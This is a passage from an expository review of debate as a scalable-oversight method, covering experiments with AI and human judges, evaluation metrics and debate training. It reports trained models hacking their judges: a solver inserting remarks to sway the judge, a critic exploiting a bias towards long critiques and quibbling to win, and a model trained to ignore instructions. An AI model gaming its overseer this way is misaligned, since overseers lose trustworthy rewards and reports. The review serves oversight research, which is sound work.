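Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic offers a "usable advantage". The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The debating model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so this advantage alone was not enough. The successful and unsuccessful pairings differed in how the critic compared with a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. In the larger Qwen pairing, that judge had a macro-F1 of 66, while the critic's decisions scored about 86. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was at most marginally better than the judge.

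The researchers had Claude Opus label transcripts by whether the judge had done its own checking. Among correct verdicts after a full debate, the three successful judges had done so at least 91% of the time. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 82% after consultancy but 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked a sample of the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large to dismiss easily.

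In one programming problem, the judge caught an error only when a critic took part. The program had to find a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only values of s below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found no errors and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge worked out the minimum again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and saw that the program accepted these values, although no such tree exists.

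In the other problem, the program gave the wrong output for n = 0, and the critic named that case. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, still accepted the program with 99% confidence. It wrote a table of checks claiming that the program handled n = 0 separately, but the program contained no code to do so.

When debate worked, the judge was about as accurate as the critic. In the three successful pairings, the critics misjudged about 11%, 9% and 22% of the solutions, and the judges who read the debates misjudged 12%, 8% and 19%. Debate let the weaker model use the stronger model's judgement, but did not make it much more accurate than the stronger model. Most of the critics' mistakes were missed flaws, often because they had accepted the proposer's understanding of the problem. If the proposer and critic share a blind spot, the judge is likely to have it too.

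These critics were also free to give their honest opinion, and nobody had trained them to mislead the judge. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can benefit from a good critic, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge could cope with a critic trying to deceive it.

### One critique was enough

Removing the later rounds, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening, made no measurable difference in the successful pairings. The two versions produced the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems. For the Claude models, the shorter version cost $0.76 per puzzle instead of $1.55.

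On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues tried replacing the critic with a second consultant, so that two models independently wrote and defended solutions. This did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge, and it lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. The critic's benefit seems to have come from providing an independent check, which another one-sided defence did not do.

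Together with Kenton and colleagues' finding that three rounds were no better than one, this limits what we can conclude from the results about debate in general. In the 2018 theory, longer debates let a weak judge settle harder questions because each reply narrows the dispute, but the gains here came from a solution and a single criticism. Elasky and colleagues leave open the possibility that longer exchanges will become useful once models are trained to use them.

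### How far the gains depend on the judge

In the larger Qwen pairing, debate's lead over consultancy depended heavily on the judge and its instructions. The lead was 14.0 points with the original instructions, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test, and 7.3 points with simpler instructions. With the original instructions and a judge as large as the debaters, it was 3.3 points. With both changes, it was 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

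Debate did no worse in any of these versions, with a macro-F1 between 83 and 85, while consultancy's score rose from 69 to 82. Irving and Askell had hoped that relative results would carry over more easily than absolute ones, but here debate's absolute score was stable and its advantage over consultancy almost disappeared. Debate's score was not stable with every judge. With gpt-oss-20B, simpler instructions lowered it from 79 to 73, partly because the model more often gave verdicts in an unreadable format.

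Elasky and colleagues describe their two-part condition as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Even a measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and the other two met neither part of the condition. The experiment therefore can't show whether a better critic would have been enough, or whether the judge's habit of checking mattered on its own.

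*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, recommends an audit before using debate to label answers. A developer would compare the critic with the unaided judge on a small set of problems with known answers, then read some short debates to see whether the judge checks what the critic says. This is a sensible precaution for programming, but for research proposals or long-term plans, the developer would first have to find problems with known answers that resemble the real ones.

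Even for code, the answer key can be wrong. In earlier experiments on a programming test called BigCodeBench, debate appeared to make judges accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw the program alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty instructions and tests. One problem required a series of dates that included both endpoints. From 1 to 10 January is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge was scored as wrong for accepting them. An automated review found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 problems.

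Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main results because models in pilot debates often reached the correct final answer through invalid reasoning. A critic who exposed the bad reasoning would push the judge towards a verdict that was wrong according to the answer key. The researchers plan to try problems with marks for individual steps.

### Questions on which stronger models disagree

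Another experiment used questions that were hard even for the debaters. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, selected expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them correct. Weaker judges who read a standard debate between the models were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers.

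The researchers compared this with a cooperative protocol in which the models look for the exact point where their reasoning diverges. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. The judge checks the shared answer if they agree and chooses between their answers if they don't. Accuracy rose to 62.1%.

Cooperation could produce this result without making the judge any better. Suppose, for example, that in 100 disputes the models settle on the correct answer 40 times and the wrong one 20 times. If the judge accepts every shared answer and gets 55% of the other 40 disputes right, it is right 62 times in total. But in the 20 cases where both models settled on the wrong answer, the judge cannot tell from their final positions that they are wrong.

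Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that their protocol and debate are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. Their result is evidence against using debate to help weak judges settle honest disagreements between experts. It does not show that cooperation would be safer if a model were trying to mislead the judge, which is the problem debate is meant to address.

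### People judging factual claims

The experiments on code and logic used only AI judges. Two experiments with people looked at whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, first alone and then after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The AI systems had reference sources to cite, so the experiment did not test only the judges' skill, and some of the benefit may have come from evidence they had not seen before.

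Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. The effect of consultancy depended on what people already believed:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. In the mainstream group, debate led consultancy by 15 points, but about half of that lead came from consultancy making people less accurate. Among sceptics, the lead was under five points and not statistically significant.

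A lone consultant was most clearly harmful when it argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Only 49% of those judges kept the right answer. Debates always included an opposing argument, and judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

Judges were still wrong after 30% of debates, and their confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts to trust. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who reported 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the debate judges.

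Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and supercomputers, and gave the debaters no reference texts. In one question, the judge had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research that it later abandoned. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

The researchers analysed 507 human judgements across five experiments, including 92 from the main debates, where accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and 80 from consultancies. After the debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After the consultancies, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. People in both groups answered twice, so a second try alone is unlikely to explain the gain from debate.

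The starting point was low partly because the researchers balanced the sample so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject, and wrote the wrong answers to fit those beliefs. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will doubt that anyone needed to ban them. Participants with a false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and those with a true one from 61.7% to 70.2%.

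The debate group also happened to start about ten points below the consultancy group and had a larger share of people with false beliefs. Weighting the two belief groups equally would give final accuracies of about 57% for debate and 46% for consultancy. Debate still comes out ahead, but the samples are too small to determine the size of the difference.

Even after the improvement, accuracy was low for questions with two possible answers, and keeping only confident verdicts raised it only somewhat. Across the main debates and those held before group discussions, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but made up only 27.6% of the total.

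### AI judges on the same claims

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, which began with much higher accuracy than people:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
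| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

GPT-5.2 made about a third fewer mistakes after debate, a net gain of 11 correct verdicts out of 198. Claude Sonnet 4 had a net loss of 12 correct verdicts out of 190, which was not quite statistically significant. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so the decline was not specific to debate. The other two small open models tested also lost accuracy after debate.

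These models had probably learned many of the facts in training. A judge who already knows the answer has little to gain from a debate and can be talked out of it. To create room for improvement, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a true or false belief about the general subject. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief, debate raised accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers had told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so it is hard to tell whether the models were persuaded or playing a role.

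Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without a persona and 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues found no comparable advantage from the beliefs they assigned, and think the difference may be due to how strong those beliefs were relative to what the model already knew.

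Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate may work best when the capability gap between the judge and the debaters is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to benefit, while the small open models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. But human judges improved, even though they presumably had the largest gap of all on these subjects. Carro and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative because they did not vary the gap independently of the judge's other characteristics.

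## How the baseline and the measure decide which protocol wins

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks. On the five tasks without a text or image, the same debates hardly beat a judge who answered alone. Both findings are relative claims, but debate looks like a clear improvement when compared with consultancy, while the comparison with the lone judge leaves it unclear whether debate is worth running. The measure matters too, because a judge can score well just by trusting an adviser who is usually right.

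### What a win over consultancy shows

In standard consultancy, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability a when it is right and b when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

(a + 1 − b) / 2.

A judge who believes nine consultants in ten, whichever answer they argue for, has a = b = 0.9 and scores 50%, the same as guessing. In a debate, the judge always hears a case for the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the usual result therefore shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They think this is worth knowing but doesn't help much in finding the best protocol.

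The size of debate's lead also depends on how gullible the judge is. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge usually sided with the consultant, and debate led by 22 points. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on people's verdicts from earlier experiments to make its stated probabilities more reliable and the model less inclined to agree. With that judge, debate led by 9 points, 77% to 68%. The debaters were also much smaller models, so the judge's training may not explain the whole difference.

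Consultancy is defensible as the worst case of RLHF, which is how Michael and colleagues intended it. Today's models mostly answer questions like these honestly, so experimenters who want to measure how well a model could mislead a judge have to instruct it to do so. Assigning answers at random also gives debate and consultancy the same starting point.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected that nobody with a real question would use an expert the way standard consultancy does, and that researchers should compare debate with the best available alternative. One of the researchers who had run consultancy experiments replied that they had never meant it for answering real questions. They wanted to measure how much useful information each method gives the judge. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, which leaves little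 room to measure the benefit of a better method. Roger accepted that standard consultancy is useful to someone trying to make debate work, but the objection still applies for someone deciding whether to use debate at all.

### Letting the consultant choose

Roger instead proposes training a consultant that chooses its own answer and is rewarded according to the probability the judge assigns to that answer being right. After training, the developer uses the answer the consultant chooses. If right answers are easier to argue for than wrong ones, even a consultant with bad intentions gets the most reward by choosing right answers.

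Roger also describes a situation in which open consultancy works better than debate. Suppose the argument for the right answer has an average convincingness of 0.1 and the argument for the wrong answer an average of −0.1, but each varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A judge who compares the two arguments in a debate picks the right answer only 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict the random part does best by always choosing the right answer, so open consultancy is right every time.

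The example assumes that reading two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is, which Roger admits is somewhat unrealistic. Another researcher objected that comparing arguments is the whole point of debate. A judge who sees one proof at a time might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational and later accept a plausible proof that it is irrational. A judge who sees both has to choose, and each debater can attack the other's proof. If false arguments are as convincing as true ones on their own, a dishonest consultant can give the wrong answer every time.

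Debate can gain from training in the same way, because a system trained to win debates also learns which answers tend to win and can choose its answer accordingly. Roger agreed when the consultancy researcher raised this point. The natural comparison for open consultancy is therefore open debate.

Kenton and colleagues made that comparison in 2024 without training the models. They reused their existing transcripts, keeping only the consultancies in which the model had been assigned the answer it would have chosen. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. This is consistent with Roger's forecast, which gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat debate on QuALITY. But the consultant was right on 88% of those questions, so a judge could have scored 88% by always agreeing.

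Judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant would have chosen the answer itself than when the experimenter had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, standard consultancy exaggerates how often an adviser is wrong but understates how hard its real mistakes are to catch.

### Separating the parts of a debate

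In a debate, unlike in a consultancy, the judge hears a second case, can compare the two, and sees each side answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates* separates these differences with two further baselines, tested on 433 questions about hidden stories. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer separately and the researchers average the resulting probabilities. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

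| Protocol | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate therefore came from giving the judge both cases. Replies could account for at most the other two, a difference small enough to be chance. Those two points may also have come from training, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the consultants had not. Judges were just as accurate in single-round debates, where nobody could reply. This experiment gives little evidence that refutation helped, although refutation is central to the theory of debate.

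Elasky and colleagues use "double consultancy" to mean something different. Their two consultants each solve the problem and defend their own solutions, which may agree. This uses as much computing to produce answers as debate does, but the judge may hear the same mistake defended twice. A result against one kind of double consultancy is weak evidence about the other.

The same researchers found that one critique without rebuttals worked as well as a full debate, so debate should have to beat that baseline too. Direct question answering is the baseline that takes the least work to run. Debate can beat it easily when the judge cannot read the text, but this is much harder when the judge can see the whole problem, because debate then has to improve on the judge's own reasoning.

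| Debate's rival | What a win for debate would show |
| --- | --- |
| Standard consultancy | Hearing both sides is better than hearing one side chosen at random |
| Open consultancy | An opponent helps the judge more than trusting the adviser's own choice |
| Double consultancy with opposing answers | Training against an opponent, or replying to one, helps |
| Direct question answering | The debate helps the judge more than it misleads |
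| One critique without rebuttal | The later rounds are worth their cost |

### Accuracy and the incentive to be honest

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also object to judging protocols by the judge's accuracy. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score the same. It would beat many real oversight methods even though it provides no oversight.

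For training, they argue, the important question is whether the system would earn more by telling the truth. Their agent score difference (ASD) measures this directly:

ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

Here p_T is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the system argues for it, and p_F is the probability the judge gives the false answer when the system argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A positive difference means the system scores higher by arguing for the true answer, and zero means it scores the same either way. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to one. They do add up to one in a debate between identical debaters who write simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we are scoring.

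Suppose we measure accuracy as the average probability the judge gives the right answer. Under OpenTrust, with a system that is right 90% of the time, that average is 0.9. It is also 0.9 in a debate where the judge always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. But the score differences are far apart:

| Protocol | Average probability given to the right answer | p_T | p_F | ASD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
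| OpenTrust, system right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Debate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 |

OpenTrust gives full reward to every answer, so training on its verdicts would do nothing to keep the system honest. In the debate, if the system switched to the false answer, the judge's confidence in its answer would fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

In their own experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which stay finite when a probability is zero. Their Brier formula simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F), so it runs from −2 to 2. They used 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. The debaters and consultants were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. A protocol they call propaganda, meant as a simple model of RLHF, shows the judge one argument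 for one answer and allows no questions.

| Protocol | Average ASD (Brier version) |
| --- | --- |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored about four times as high as consultancy, but its lead over the unaided judge was modest. In the simultaneous debates, that lead was four to five percentage points in the average probability given to the right answer. With 100 questions, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and the researchers describe the experiment as a small demonstration.

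The gap between propaganda and consultancy is more surprising, since both are supposed to resemble RLHF. The researchers suggest that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But they also gave the models different instructions. The propaganda models received the debaters' instructions, which mention an opponent, while the consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. We can't tell from the experiment which difference lowered the score under consultancy, but the results show that debate's lead over "RLHF" can be large or small depending on which imitation of RLHF the experimenter chooses.

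The Brier version also adds less to the older measure than it seems to. When the experimenter assigns answers at random in standard consultancy, the average probability given to the right answer is ½ + (p_T − p_F)/2, so the two measures rank protocols identically. The logarithmic version can rank them differently. A trusting judge with p_T = 0.9 and p_F = 0.5 and a suspicious judge with p_T = 0.5 and p_F = 0.1 both give the right answer an average probability of 0.7, but their logarithmic score differences are 0.59 and 1.61. A developer should use the version that matches the training reward. If the reward is the share of votes a debater wins, as in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the matching version is the plain difference in probabilities.

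Both versions need an answer key and rely on models that argue dishonestly only because someone told them to. Both are also averages, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst score differences too, because a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough for an AI system to escape.

### Base rates

OpenTrust scores well because its adviser is usually right. The share of cases in which the adviser is right is called the base rate. Take 100 answers from an adviser who is right 90% of the time, and a judge who always agrees:

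| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accepts | 90 | 10 |
| Judge rejects | 0 | 0 |

The judge is 90% accurate and catches none of the ten mistakes. Now compare a judge who checks the answers, accepting 90% of the right ones and rejecting 80% of the wrong ones:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accepts | 81 | 2 |
| Judge rejects | 9 | 8 |

This judge catches eight of the ten mistakes but is only 89% accurate, so a comparison based on accuracy would rank it below the judge who does nothing.

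The F1 score for right answers does not solve the problem. The judge who always agrees has 90 true positives, 10 false positives and no false negatives, so the F1 score is 0.95. If we treat wrong answers as the positive class, the same judge scores zero. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* describes this as a general weakness of F1, because the score depends on which class the researcher calls positive.

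Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.47 for the judge who always agrees and 0.76 for the one who checks. It corrects the main fault of plain accuracy, which is that a judge can score well by ignoring the rarer class. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) notes that researchers also use the name for a formula that combines average precision and average recall, and that the two can differ by up to 0.5. A paper that reports macro-F1 should therefore specify which formula it uses.

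The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth, from −1 for always wrong to 1 for always right:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TN is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects. For the judge who checks, this is (81 × 8 − 2 × 9) / √(83 × 90 × 10 × 17), or about 0.56. For the judge who always agrees, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers usually count as zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only when the judge does well in all four cells of the table. Kenton and colleagues chose it in 2026 partly because it can reveal both a judge who accepts too much and one who rejects too much.

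Both measures still depend on the base rate. Suppose the judge who checks moves to questions on which the adviser is right only half the time, and treats right and wrong answers exactly as before:

| Measure | Always agrees, adviser right 90% | Checks, adviser right 90% | Checks, adviser right 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
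| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% | 85% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers the judge rejects. Only this measure stays the same when the base rate changes. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing AI judges, partly for that reason.

The accuracy reported for standard consultancy is already a balanced accuracy, because it gives equal weight to consultants who are right and consultants who are wrong. This is the best argument for assigning answers at random. But a researcher can get the same benefit by running open consultancy and reporting balanced accuracy, which also tests the judge on mistakes the consultant actually makes.

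Even balanced accuracy is not enough for a developer who plans to train on the verdicts, because the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the adviser is right. When the adviser is right 90% of the time, the judge who checks accepts 83 of 100 answers, of which 2 (about 2%) are wrong. When the adviser is right half the time, the same judge accepts 55, of which 10 (18%) are wrong. Training on the second set of verdicts would reward mistakes far more often, although the judge is no worse.

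### Stating a relative claim

For a relative claim to be useful, researchers have to name the rival protocol and state whether the adviser chose its own answer. They should also describe the questions, give the base rate and define the measure. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether debate helped the judge reason or only beat a weak baseline.

The claim should also include the time and resources each protocol used. Which protocol uses less depends on whose time we count. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which saved the judge's time but required two experts. Debate training can also be slower because part of each batch goes to training the critic. In the 2026 runs by Kenton and colleagues, that share was about half.

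Elasky and colleagues tested debate on competition programming problems where about 26% of the proposed programs were wrong. In the larger Qwen pairing, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 14 points over open consultancy with the same proposer, but it also required running a critic. The size of the gain depended on the judge's instructions, and the researchers consider the lower figure more robust.

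## Experiments that train the debaters

Most of the debaters described so far were existing models following instructions. The theory concerns play at equilibrium, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that only follows a prompt to play near it.

Training could make debate work better or worse. A debater that loses whenever its opponent exposes a false claim should learn to stop making false claims. But it is also rewarded whenever the judge makes a mistake in its favour, so it may learn to win by causing such mistakes instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. The proofs show that even one systematic error can let the wrong side win, so it matters whether training finds such errors in practice.

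### Debaters trained on hidden stories

NYU's Alignment Research Group trained debaters to see whether debate could "withstand optimization pressure". Its early results, from debates with one speech per side, were ambiguous. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, but it also became more accurate as consultants, which had trained without an opponent, became more skilled.

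The group's full experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used debates with two speeches per side about stories the judge could not read. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and training went as follows:

1. The model learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4.
2. It then debated against itself. At each of its turns it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each.
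3. Each speech received a score equal to the judge's average final confidence in the model's side.
4. A method called direct preference optimisation made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring speech of each pair.

None of these scores required an answer key. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The reported p-value is below one in a million. A value that low is hard to get from a four-point change on 433 questions unless the analysis counts several verdicts per question, so the p-value may overstate the certainty. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and 50% by the end, but became no more accurate.

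Training also changed how much the debaters and consultants quoted from the story. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words as they had at the start. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that change was barely statistically significant, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Debaters who did well with the original judge also did well when GPT-4o was the judge (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Some of what the consultants learned apparently worked only on the judge they had trained with.

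These debaters always argued for an assigned answer. Training could make them more persuasive, but the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a system answer correctly more often, which is what the method is mainly for.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The model could reason privately before writing. A fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether Alice's final answer was correct.

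The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was supervising a stronger model. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

They compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In the baseline, the judge saw her solution without criticism. This resembles the trained open consultancy that Roger proposed, since Alice chose her own answer and learned to convince the judge of it. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, to estimate how well the model could do with a perfect reward.

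| Training method | Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critic | Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | 274 |
| Debate | Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 253 |
| True labels | Answer key | 77.3% | 227 |

These figures are for held-out problems. To describe the result, Kenton and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the baseline and the answer key debate recovers:

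(debate − no critic) / (true labels − no critic) = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The same result can therefore be reported as a gain of two percentage points, a 45% recovery, or an error rate of about 25%. The two-point gain supports the relative claim that debate is a better training method than the baseline. An absolute claim would depend on the error rate, which is far above the 1% used as an example in the safety calculations.

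The 45% figure leaves out the problems that Alice gets wrong even when trained with the answer key, which came to 227 per 1,000. Training on the judge's verdicts without a critic added about 47 mistakes per 1,000, and debate removed 21 of those. The figure is useful for assessing the quality of the reward, but it is a poor guide to how often the system is right. A recovery of 100% would still have left an error rate of nearly 23%. The figure also depends heavily on the accuracy reached by training with the answer key. If that accuracy had peaked at 75%, the same two-point gain would have counted as a recovery of 89%.

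The recovered share is also uncertain. The ranges published with the accuracies imply a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 3.5 points for the gain and about 17% to 79% for the recovered share. The true uncertainty is larger because the researchers, as they acknowledge, counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had only three runs without a critic, four debate runs with slightly different settings, and one run with the answer key.

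### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

Without a critic, Alice's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while her reward kept rising. With debate, her accuracy levelled off near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this difference after the peak more important than the two-point gain.

The researchers had to check Alice's answers against the answer key to find each peak. A developer using debate on questions without known answers could not do this. In the runs without a critic, such a developer would see the reward improving and keep training while the system got worse. Comparing peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that someone stops training at the best moment.

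The researchers define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, Alice learned to add remarks meant to influence the judge instead of solving the problem. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice did not learn to add these remarks, although she still took shortcuts in her reasoning.

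Kenton and colleagues suspect that the higher peak has the same cause. While the judge remains hard to fool, Alice gains more by improving her mathematics than her persuasion. They have not established the mechanism, and they can't explain why accuracy under debate levels off below the accuracy reached with the answer key.

Another result suggests why judge hacking spreads so easily. Alice's reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones when it came from the answer key, but this gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. The contrast was even clearer when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. Their explanation is that a mathematical technique helps with some problems, while a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any problem. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model a habit that it uses on every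 problem.

Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions instead of assessing one at a time, and Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps, and her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Training a critic adds a second player that can learn to fool the judge. In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues, who report these runs in a post about the work, think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

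They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised Bob for going over. This prevented the collapse but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. The favourable results therefore come from debates with short critiques, and a harder subject might need longer ones.

Kenton and colleagues do not need Bob to be honest, since only Alice's solutions matter after training. They compare him to a lawyer who makes the strongest case he can, true or not, so that only a very convincing solution survives. In the transcripts, Bob found real gaps in Alice's reasoning. The researchers were less reassured that he also quibbled over the wording of problems and emphatically demanded that the judge reject her answer.

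Instructions did little to change this behaviour. Bob's usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but he had almost stopped by the end because he received more reward when Alice lost. A Bob with a more combative prompt learned to behave in the same way. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, the reward trained her to ignore the instruction, and she reached a similar peak accuracy. They call this a mild test, since ignoring a prompt may be much easier than giving up a goal acquired in training.

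Another experiment tested whether Bob could persuade the judge of the truth. The researchers froze Alice and used the answer key to reward Bob in one of two ways. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Evidently, a critic can classify a solution correctly and still have difficulty convincing a weaker judge. In the successful pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, by contrast, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic.

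Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made hacking faster. The judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when Alice could answer the critique. With that extra round, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was with a single critique under the normal judge. The extra round made no difference under the normal judge.

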